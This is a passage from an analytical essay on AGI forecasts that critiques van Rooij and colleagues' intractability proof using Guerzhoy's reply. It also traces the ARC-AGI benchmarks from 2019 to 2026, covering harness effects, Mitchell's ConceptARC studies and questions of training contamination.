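The argument starts from Fodor and Pylyshyn's idea of symbols that obey rules regardless of what they stand for. For example, "A" always follows from "A and B". The author asked GPT-3 whether, if the moon is made of green cheese and cows chew cud, the moon is made of green cheese. It answered no, apparently because the moon is not made of cheese. The essay then compares English with the programming language Python, whose grammar we know is a system of explicit rules because people wrote it. Language models write grammatical Python without being programmed with those rules. Their success therefore does not show that Python lacks rules, and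 by the same reasoning their fluent English does not show that the human mind lacks them.

That part of the argument is sound, but it undermines the forecast. If a network can produce the same output as a rule-based system while working differently, a machine might match human performance without having a human kind of mind. The author needed a reason why imitation would fail, and argued that deep learning struggles when people use symbols to plan or create. One example was a form of assignment that Python's designers added in 2018. A model trained on older code would not know that it was legal, whereas a programmer could look it up in the grammar. But a model can also read the grammar if a programmer provides it, or run the code to see whether Python accepts it. Later models also handle the green-cheese question easily. In 2026, Brockman described a system that wrote and improved low-level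 code from a design document. This was the sort of planning that the author had expected to remain difficult.

Even if the essay had been right about deep learning in 2022, its forecast would still have needed an argument about the following 20 years. The essay says that adding a classical symbol system to deep learning would not produce AGI either, but it gives almost no reason, and elsewhere it predicts that such combinations could be very powerful.

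The probability is also too extreme for the argument, which depends on three claims: that deep learning cannot manipulate symbols properly, that AGI requires this, and that nobody will find a way to supply it by 2043. If the claims were independent and the author was 90% sure of each, the chance that all three are true would be 0.9³, or about 73%. That leaves a 27% chance that at least one is false and the argument no longer rules out AGI, which is higher than the Future Fund's estimate. To bring it down to 1%, the author would have to be about 99.7% sure of every claim. The author changed the original title after readers objected to its confidence, but the essay had already concluded, much less confidently, that nobody could yet tell whether AGI was 10 or 500 years away.

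## A claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

A mathematical proof could justify the near-certainty that the 2022 essay failed to support. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest are cognitive scientists at Radboud University, and their four co-authors work in psychology, logic, computer science and philosophy. They concluded that learning human-level cognition from data takes so many resources that AGI is astronomically unlikely within a few decades. Allen had only expected progress to be slow, and Lake and colleagues had doubted one way of training networks. Van Rooij and colleagues claimed to rule out every learning method, including those nobody has invented yet, so an engineer could not answer them by promising a better one.

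### Intractable problems

Suppose someone has *n* parcels and wants to know whether some of them together weigh exactly 100 kilograms. Each parcel is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ selections to try. The table compares this with a problem that takes *n*² steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

| *n* | Time for *n*² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
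| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Even a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only ten more parcels in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and *intractable* if no such method exists.

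There are better ways to choose parcels than trying every selection, but nobody has found one that is always fast. Checking a proposed answer is easy because it only requires adding up the weights. Sudoku is another problem whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find (Quanta Magazine, 2023). NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. The parcel problem is NP-hard. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most computer scientists believe they do. If they do, no method is fast on every example of an NP-hard problem, though many examples may still be easy.

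### An engineer with perfect data

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a person. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution *D*. Each sample pairs a situation *s*, described by a string of *n* binary digits, with a behaviour *b* that a person might display in it. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the subset that people might display in situation *s*. The formal problem, *AI-by-Learning*, is as follows.

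- *Given:* a whole number *K* and a way of drawing samples from *D*.
- *Task:* find a program no longer than *K* for an algorithm *A* that, with probability at least δ(*n*), satisfies

P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. Both δ and ε must be *non-negligible*, meaning at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d* when *n* is large. This is a very weak requirement. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might display two of them, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. With *n* at 100 and ε at 1/*n*², Ingenia's program has to succeed only 25.01% of the time. With δ also at 1/*n*², she has to find such a program in only one attempt out of 10,000.

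Van Rooij and colleagues make their imagined engineer's work easier in other ways too. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, present or future. They also grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist. They reason that if the task is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who train their models on messy text from the internet.

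### The reduction

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues used a *reduction*. They showed that anyone with a fast way to solve it could also quickly solve a problem already believed to have no fast solution.

That problem is *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone receives samples that each pair a string of *n* binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts the final digit perfectly, or no program of that length predicts it with a probability above

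1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*))

where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *n* is 10,000 and *c* is 0.5, the second term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so such a program is hardly better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which of the two is true.

A cipher suggests why it is hard to tell perfect prediction from coin-tossing. Someone with the key can work out every digit of a coded message with a short program. To anyone else the digits look random, and finding the program may mean trying an enormous number of keys. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning efficient programs from examples is NP-hard, which had been an open question for decades. Van Rooij and colleagues base the intractability of Perfect-vs-Chance on his proof.

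Their reduction starts by supposing that Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

1. Take any set of samples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the final digits as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run Ingenia's method on them to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh samples and record how often it is right.
4. Repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
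5. If the best program is noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, repeated runs of Ingenia's method should eventually produce a program that beats chance. For example, if one run in 100 succeeds, the chance that 500 runs all fail is under 1%. If no program of the permitted length can beat chance, nothing the method produces will pass the test. The procedure therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which should be impossible, so Ingenia cannot have a fast method. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the *Ingenia Theorem*.

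### From the theorem to a forecast

Van Rooij and colleagues then apply the theorem to real companies. They argue that claiming AGI is inevitable requires a tractable procedure that is sure to find it, and that the theorem rules out any such procedure. Every existing system was produced in a feasible time, so by their argument it cannot have solved the problem. They conclude that such systems do not capture human behaviour "even approximately" and are at best *decoys*, which impress people until someone tests them rigorously.

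Van Rooij and colleagues also reject building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly use machine learning to produce each ability and quickly join the results, they would have a fast way to build the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. By the same reasoning, van Rooij and colleagues deny that anyone can build even one complete ability, such as language or reasoning, because people can use each one in an unlimited range of situations.

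The paper's standard for inevitability is too strict to support its forecast. Engineers who expect AGI soon rarely claim to have a procedure that provably finds it. They claim that their methods have kept improving and probably will continue to, and they could be right without a proof. The theorem therefore supports the forecast only if it shows that learning will fail, not just that its success is unproven.

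### Whose behaviour is in the data?

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied to the theorem in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published it, and summarised his reply the same year in a machine-learning workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. He accepts that the proof shows some patterns are unlearnable even though an efficient program can generate examples of them. But van Rooij and colleagues claimed that *human behaviour* is unlearnable, and they never showed that it is one of those patterns.

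The gap is in step 1 of the reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues describe *D* as a distribution of human behaviour, but the formal problem does not restrict it to that, and the samples given to Ingenia's method in step 1 may have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore rules out a method that can learn every pattern a short program could produce, including ciphers, when Ingenia only needs one that can learn how people behave. The generous conditions make her task easier in several respects, but this requirement makes it much harder, so the real task could be easier than hers.

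The mistake is easy to see if we apply the argument to image classification. Let *s* be a photograph and *b* the answer to whether it shows a cat. The reduction works exactly as before, so it would imply that no feasible method could learn to recognise cats even slightly better than chance. But neural networks do this very well. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that recognising cats is a narrow task whereas human cognition is open-ended, a distinction they draw elsewhere in the paper, but it plays no part in the formal problem. The reduction uses only two behaviours, 0 and 1, which is as narrow as a task can be.

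### Hard in general, easy in the shop

The parcel problem shows how something can be NP-hard without troubling the people who face it. Suppose a shopkeeper has seven weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 grams and wants to make exactly 77 grams. There are 2⁷, or 128, selections, but she doesn't need to try them all. Starting with the heaviest, she takes each weight that fits into what remains:

77 − 64 = 13
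13 − 8 = 5
5 − 4 = 1
1 − 1 = 0

She skips 32, 16 and 2 because they are too heavy when she reaches them, and finishes after considering seven weights. With 50 weights that doubled in the same way, she would need 50 steps instead of more than a quadrillion. The method works whenever each weight is heavier than all the smaller ones combined. The problem as a whole is still NP-hard, and the method would fail on many other sets of weights, but she never encounters those.

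Learning can be easy for a similar reason. Imagine a lamp controlled by a panel of 20 switches, which has about a million possible settings. If the lamp follows just one of the switches, an observer can try random settings and eliminate every switch that disagrees with the lamp. Each trial eliminates about half of the remaining wrong switches, so ten trials are usually enough: the expected number of wrong switches left is 19/2¹⁰, or about 0.02. But if a hidden cipher controls the lamp, the observer will learn nothing useful from ten trials.

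The observer succeeds in the first case because of an inductive bias, the expectation that only one switch matters. No bias can suit every possible panel. The question for AI is whether the biases of real learning systems suit human behaviour well enough, which a theorem about every possible panel cannot settle.

Human language has much structure that such biases can exploit. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible five-word sequences. Qwen3's training text, at about 27 trillion words, could contain at most one in every 3.7 million of them. A model that had to memorise each sequence separately would fail. Guerzhoy suspects that the theorem appeals to people because they have this kind of model in mind. The picture is accurate for *n-gram models*, an older kind of language model that relies on counts of short word sequences. But most of the 10²⁰ sequences are nonsense, and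 the rest share grammar and meaning, so a neural network can learn from the sentences it has seen to produce new ones.

### What a successful proof would need

Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. One is that anyone who tries must define "human-like" precisely enough to prove something about it. Saying that the data come from people is not enough, because the proof needs a mathematical property of human behaviour that makes it hard to learn. Guerzhoy considers one possible definition for language, that even experts cannot tell the machine's side of a conversation from a person's, but admits that not all sceptics would accept it. He thinks the relevant cognitive science is not yet developed enough to supply what such proofs need.

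The other barrier is inductive bias. For any single pattern, there is a fast "learner" that already contains the answer and ignores the data. A proof about human behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out every method. It has to show that particular kinds of learning system, with the biases they actually have, will not find the answer. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, came close to acknowledging this in an early report of the theorem, based on a talk by van Rooij. It reported that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network design.

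A defender of the proof might look for the hard patterns in human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can, in principle, carry out any computation, including a cipher. But the person must first learn the procedure and the key, and a machine can follow the same instructions. Shown only the coded digits, the person would do no better than the machine, so a machine that behaved like a human would fail too. Guerzhoy also warns that anyone who restricts the proof to a difficult subset of behaviour must define that subset, which raises the original problem again.

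Even a repaired theorem would not provide a date, because it would describe how the work grows as situations become more complex, not how much work is needed at the level of complexity people deal with. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mostly concern exact and fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. This is partly unfair to van Rooij and colleagues, who allowed for random methods and very rough approximations, but they did require a fully general solution. Their claim about the "next few decades" also needs an estimate of how much work is required, which no theorem of this kind contains.

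Guerzhoy also makes a weaker argument, from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures were intractable, he argues, then either P equals NP or humans are the result of an almost impossibly lucky event. He would sooner doubt that P and NP differ. This counts against the sweeping statement in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract that "creating" human-level cognition is intractable. It doesn't bear on the theorem itself, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour and had far more time than any company does.

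### The 2026 restatement

Van Rooij and Guest returned to the theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*, 2026). They wrote that the sun would die before anyone created AGI through machine learning. In the preprint, they also stated that machine learning would never yield a tractable account of general abilities such as reasoning and planning. In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that there is no good reason to expect one. Radboud University's announcement, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems can "never" reach human-level cognition through training and will not even get close.

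In 2024 the forecast covered a few decades. By 2026 van Rooij and Guest had extended it to billions of years without offering a new proof, and their article does not address Guerzhoy's objection, which had been circulating since November 2024. They also repeat that careful tests expose AI systems as decoys. Tests of particular abilities can support or weaken that claim, and networks have failed some of these tests and later passed them. The theorem adds nothing to those tests, and if people use it to dismiss every good result as the product of a careless test, they make the forecast impossible to disprove.

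### AI as a tool for theories of the mind

The title of van Rooij and colleagues' 2024 paper refers to a different thesis, that cognitive scientists should use AI as a source of concepts, proofs and simulations for developing theories, as many did in the 1970s and 1980s. Longuet-Higgins had proposed something similar, a cognitive science in which researchers would write their theories as programs. Van Rooij and colleagues contrast this use of AI with *makeism*, the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it, and some makeists also believe that building one is necessary. One of the paper's examples is Simon's 1957 speech, in which he inferred from programs that solved some problems that machines would soon handle all of them.

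Complexity theory is already useful in this way. Many cognitive scientists accept the *Tractable Cognition thesis*. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that people have limited resources, so a process that would take them millions of years cannot be how they think. Suppose a theory holds that whenever people learn something new, they check every combination of their beliefs for contradictions. With 100 beliefs there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and at a billion checks per second the process would take 40 trillion years. A psychologist can reject the theory without running an experiment, or can look for restrictions on people's beliefs that would make the checking easy. The argument about AGI lacks that second step, because nobody has worked out which features of human behaviour make it easy or hard to learn.

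Van Rooij and Guest also argue that predicting behaviour does not explain it. People compiled accurate tide tables long before they knew that the moon's gravity causes tides. Similarly, the parts of a digital clock can correlate with those of an analogue one, though the two clocks work differently. A language model that predicted everything a person would say might, like a tide table, leave the cause unexplained. This objection would stand even if the Ingenia Theorem did not apply to human behaviour. But a machine can still help explain behaviour. V-JEPA learned from videos to expect objects to persist, so psychologists know that this expectation need not be built in. This does not prove that infants learn it the same way, but theorists can no longer claim that they could not.

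### Who can check the proof

Deciding whether the reduction is valid takes knowledge of complexity theory, and experience with children or language models is of little use. The team had that knowledge, since two of its members work in computer science and logic. They also did what Ballantyne recommends for questions that cross disciplines, by working with people from the other fields. Their mistake was in what they took the result to be about, and peer reviewers did not stop it. *D* does not mean human behaviour throughout the argument, and an outsider can check this without being able to follow Hirahara's mathematics.

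As Guerzhoy says, van Rooij and colleagues deserve credit for stating their argument formally, because this let him find the exact step that fails. He also sorted other sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they imply. A surprising number come down to the same claim, that a machine could in principle have some human ability but could not learn it from a feasible amount of data. To prove this, cognitive scientists would have to describe the ability exactly, and complexity theorists would have to show that real learning systems cannot acquire it. Enthusiasts have no proof either, and Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, it will be before anyone proves that such a system is possible.

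## ARC-AGI: a test for machines based on developmental psychology

Guerzhoy doubted that cognitive scientists could yet define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove anything about it. A looser definition is enough for a test, and François Chollet had already designed one. He was a deep-learning engineer at Google who had written Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) drew on research with infants to define what machines lacked, and made a set of puzzles to measure it.

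### Skill and the ability to acquire it

AI researchers had usually measured progress by comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as chess. Chollet thought this was a mistake. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and could presumably learn many other things. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers or from millions of practice games, in which case it doesn't show what else the program could learn. Developers can give a program as much skill as they like at a fixed task by building in more knowledge or supplying more data.

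He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Without the weights he gave to different tasks and ways of training, his formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has practised. Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and become equally good at the same new game, one after 10 units of practice and the other after 990. Adding knowledge and practice gives divisors of 20 and 1,000, so by this measure the first system is 50 times as intelligent on this task. The units are invented, and Chollet thought it would be impractical to quantify prior knowledge fully.

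### Core knowledge

If prior knowledge affects the result, a fair test should assume only what people and machines can both be expected to start with. Chollet took his list from *core knowledge*, a theory that the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke developed from experiments with infants. Babies cannot answer questions, but they tend to look longer at events that surprise them, such as a ball that seems to pass through a solid wall. Spelke and her colleagues concluded that people are born with a few systems for making sense of the world. Chollet used four, the first two of which resemble the intuitive physics and intuitive psychology on Lake and colleagues' list:

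- *Objects* hold together, persist and affect each other only by contact.
- *Agents* pursue goals.
- *Number* covers comparing, adding and subtracting small quantities.
- *Geometry* covers distance, direction and whether one thing is inside another.

The puzzles avoid anything people have to learn, including words, arrows and pictures of cats. Chollet admitted that psychologists had not settled exactly what is innate. He argued that engineers should program core knowledge into any general AI, and cited Lake and colleagues in support, although their own claim was weaker.

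### A puzzle about a red shape

Chollet called his puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and the original set is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, each a pair of coloured grids showing before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new case, with every cell correct.

In a simplified version of one puzzle, the first example starts with a red shape near the top of the grid and a blue square below it, with four empty rows between them. In the output, the blue square hasn't moved and the red shape is resting on it. The rule "move red down four rows" fits this example but not the second, where the red shape starts six columns to the left of the blue square and ends up touching its left side. The rule that fits both is that the red shape moves towards the blue square until they touch. In the test grid,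 the red shape is at the bottom and the blue square is at the top, so the solver should draw the red shape directly below the blue square.

People find this easy because they see the red cells as one object that can move and be stopped. A program without that idea has only a table of numbers, and a 10-by-10 grid with ten colours can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

Chollet tried to make memorisation useless. Each of his 1,000 puzzles was different, and he kept 200 of them secret. Three examples per puzzle are also far too few for a network that learns each task from thousands. He wanted the test to be "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance", and recommended avoiding tasks for which anyone could generate new data at will. As far as he knew, no existing machine-learning method could make meaningful progress on ARC.

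### From 2019 to 2026

For five years he seemed to be right. In 2020 the winner of the first contest, which drew 913 teams, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, after four more years of massive scaling, scored about 5%. In 2024 LeGris and colleagues, including Lake, found that the average person solved 64% of the public evaluation puzzles, though almost every puzzle was solved by at least one participant.

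Two methods ended the plateau in 2024. A contest team reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, in which a network adjusts its connections using the examples in each puzzle before it answers. In December, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation.

By then Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop had set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run the test. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but more complicated rules. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take an average of 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. More than 400 people tried the new puzzles. The average participant got about 60% right, but people had solved every puzzle the foundation kept. The table uses results on hidden puzzles where available, though not always from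 the same set.

| Date | Version | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Contest winner | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | 1 | Contest team using test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 75.7% to 87.5% | – |
| 2026 | 1 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 per puzzle |
| 2025 | 2 | OpenAI's o3 | about 3% | – |
| December 2025 | 2 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
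| December 2025 | 2 | Anthropic's Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| December 2025 | 2 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 per puzzle |
| 2026 | 2 | Leading models | over 90% | – |
| March 2026 | 3 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | 3 | Anthropic's Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | 3 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 in all |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | $18,817 in all |

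In results that ARC Prize published in December 2025, Poetiq's system scored a little over twice as high as the contest winner but cost 150 times as much. That difference in cost matters because ARC-AGI is a test of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of all three versions of the test, found efficiency gaps of more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy.

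### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. Each game has several levels, and the player may later need something discovered early on, such as that touching a certain object opens a door. The games use core knowledge, and the foundation tried to make them different from existing video games and from each other. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

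A machine's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level it completes,

score = (*h* / *a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions it took and *h* is the median for people who completed the level. There is a cap on the credit for beating people, and later levels count for more. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human median earns 25% for a level. If it does this on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck, its score for the game is

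(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 × 25% = 10%

A model that scores 0.50% may therefore have completed some early levels very inefficiently, rather than one game in 200. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people completed each one. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimated from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

The first models after the release made no progress. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By the end of July the record was 30.2%, and Astra more than doubled it on 3 September.

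### Why Astra has two scores

A *harness* is the software that shows a model the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of the past it can see. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discards a model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning. When the record gets too long, it uses *compaction*, which replaces the older part with a summary.

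OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. With those settings, it also produced a sixth as much text. Chollet largely accepted the point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objected to harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, but not to general settings available to every customer.

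The foundation had good reason to worry about tailored harnesses. Researchers at Duke University designed one using a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The Provider Adapter contains no game-specific strategies, so Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is misleading when it reports a view that Astra's result relied on scaffolding inaccessible to rivals. Rivals cannot use OpenAI's own settings, but those settings contain no instructions for playing the games.

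The harness makes a big difference to the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW also corrected its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

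The 62.7% score is better for comparing different companies' models, but 99.9% is the fairer comparison with people, because people playing the games can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The foundation still believes a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness. The news site EconoTimes was still reporting both scores on 28 October 2026.

Astra's action counts were more surprising than either score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that in the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But Astra cost more than the human testers. The hidden set used for these results has 55 games, so the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. The testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

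### Melanie Mitchell's experiments

A solver can draw the right grid for the wrong reason. To detect this, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who studies how people and machines make analogies, worked with Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Odouard on a set of 160 easier puzzles, introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). The puzzles are divided into 16 groups, each built around one idea, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". A solver who understands the idea should be able to solve most of the puzzles in its group, but a trick that works on one puzzle will probably fail on the next.

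Later that year, Mitchell and two colleagues reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) that people solved 91% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved only 33%, even when given detailed instructions and a worked example. That gap soon closed, and the group began to examine whether models found the intended rules. For *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), they gave the puzzles to the reasoning models o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models saw the grids as text or as images, and worked with or without the ability to run Python programs. They had to state the rule in words as well as draw the answer grid. Human judges then decided whether each rule was wrong, correct in the way the designers intended, or correct only by accident.

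A hypothetical puzzle illustrates the last category. In it, the largest shape always turns green. If that shape happens to have the highest colour number in every example, a model could output the rule "change the shape with the highest number" and still produce the right grid. A person looking at colours would never think of this rule, because the numbers exist only in the text version.

With text, o3 got about three-quarters of the grids right, slightly more than people did at their first attempt. But its rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did, so accuracy alone overstated its grasp of the ideas. With images, every model's accuracy fell sharply, to less than a third at best. Here accuracy alone understated the models' grasp, because they often stated the intended rule but failed to apply it.

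The experiment is limited because a model's stated rule may not be the one it used, and because the researchers had collected people's rules only for puzzles those people solved. The models also date from 2025, well before Astra. In September 2026, when models were close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) returned to it in *PotARCin*. They asked whether success on the existing puzzles reflects the competence that Chollet meant to measure, rather than making harder ones. Their criterion is that a solver who has really acquired a rule should be able to reuse it in closely related tasks.

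### Did machines reach the target, or did the test miss it?

A very small network provides the best evidence that the first version of ARC failed to measure general intelligence. In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant reported, in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), that a transformer with 75 million parameters had solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Its developers trained it only on ARC data, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. This is the company's own claim, and the network scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. But nobody would call it generally intelligent, because its skill came from a design built around two-dimensional grids and from extra training examples made by altering the originals, as Chollet had described for chess.

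The foundation thinks that something similar happened with the large models on both of the first two versions. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, until it has practised something close to every puzzle it will meet. Chollet had wanted a test that nobody could practise for, but he had not foreseen that a machine could write its own practice material. As evidence, the foundation reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle presented only as numbers. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the instructions had not mentioned ARC or colours.

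In its favour, the first version separated models that only predict text from models that reason at length, when many other tests did not. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the reasoning models later became very useful for programming, while the older kind still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The people who run the test gave this favourable account in hindsight, but Mitchell's group also found that models without such reasoning did much worse on ConceptARC.

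Practice explains less of Astra's success on the third version. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, and the model had to discover the goal of each. Astra recorded their rules in a compact notation it invented as it played. OpenAI could have trained it on other invented games, but even then it had to apply what it had learned to rules it had not seen. Doing so is a good part of what Chollet meant by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Astra's other abilities weaken this objection but do not remove it, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a hospital or a law firm.

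So both readings are partly right, and which one is nearer the truth depends on prior knowledge and earlier experience, which none of the tests measured. Chollet's formula divides by both, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes within a game. It leaves out a person's childhood, and Astra's training on a vast amount of human writing and extensive practice at solving problems. Astra is more efficient than the median person by the test's measure but might be far less efficient by the full formula, which nobody has worked out how to calculate. It is fair to ignore the earlier training when asking what machines can do in an unfamiliar situation, but Chollet's definition of intelligence requires counting it.

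### What Chollet predicted

Chollet expected a successful ARC solver to have core knowledge built in by hand and to look like *program synthesis*, a method that searches for a short program to turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. He also expected that a machine that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called these claims highly speculative and said they might prove as wrong as Newell's hope in 1973 that progress at chess would lead to broad abilities.

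Chollet's later statements were bolder. In June 2024 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that large language models were a dead end on the way to AGI, and that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to them. Afifi-Sabet revisited the OpenAI remark in 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. When o3's results came out six months after the interview, Chollet called them a surprising and important advance, but predicted that o3 would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. It scored about 3%. In August 2025 he said he now expected AGI in about five years instead of ten, because models had begun to adapt to new problems.

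In its paper on the third version, which Chollet designed, the foundation wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were "still well outside our reach". It had also expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people, even when they solved the games. Astra proved that expectation wrong less than six months after the release.

A defender can point out that Chollet's narrower claim has held up. Making text-predicting models larger did not solve ARC, and the breakthrough needed a new method, training in extended reasoning. But companies built the reasoning models out of large language models, so large language models were hardly a dead end. Chollet was partly right about programs too. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game, including a maze-solver. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is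 Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) also showed that program synthesis guided by core knowledge, with no neural network, could solve 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The leading models did much better without anyone programming core knowledge into them.

Developmental psychology helped Chollet find a weakness in the machines of 2019 that most engineers' tests had missed, but it gave him no way to tell how long that weakness would last. The first version of the test went unbeaten for about five years, the second for little more than one, and the third for about six months. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. Research on infants is much less helpful for designing such tests, and it will be harder to find tasks that two people in ten can do on their first try.

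## Dated predictions by Gary Marcus, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis

Marcus, Hinton and Hassabis all trained in the study of the mind, so if discipline determined forecasts, theirs should be similar. Marcus has a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences from MIT, where he studied under Steven Pinker. Hinton studied experimental psychology at Cambridge, then took a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh under Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had suggested the name "cognitive science". Hassabis studied computer science before taking a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London. He showed that people with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, also lose the ability to imagine rich new scenes, according to the transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford (McDowell, 2026).

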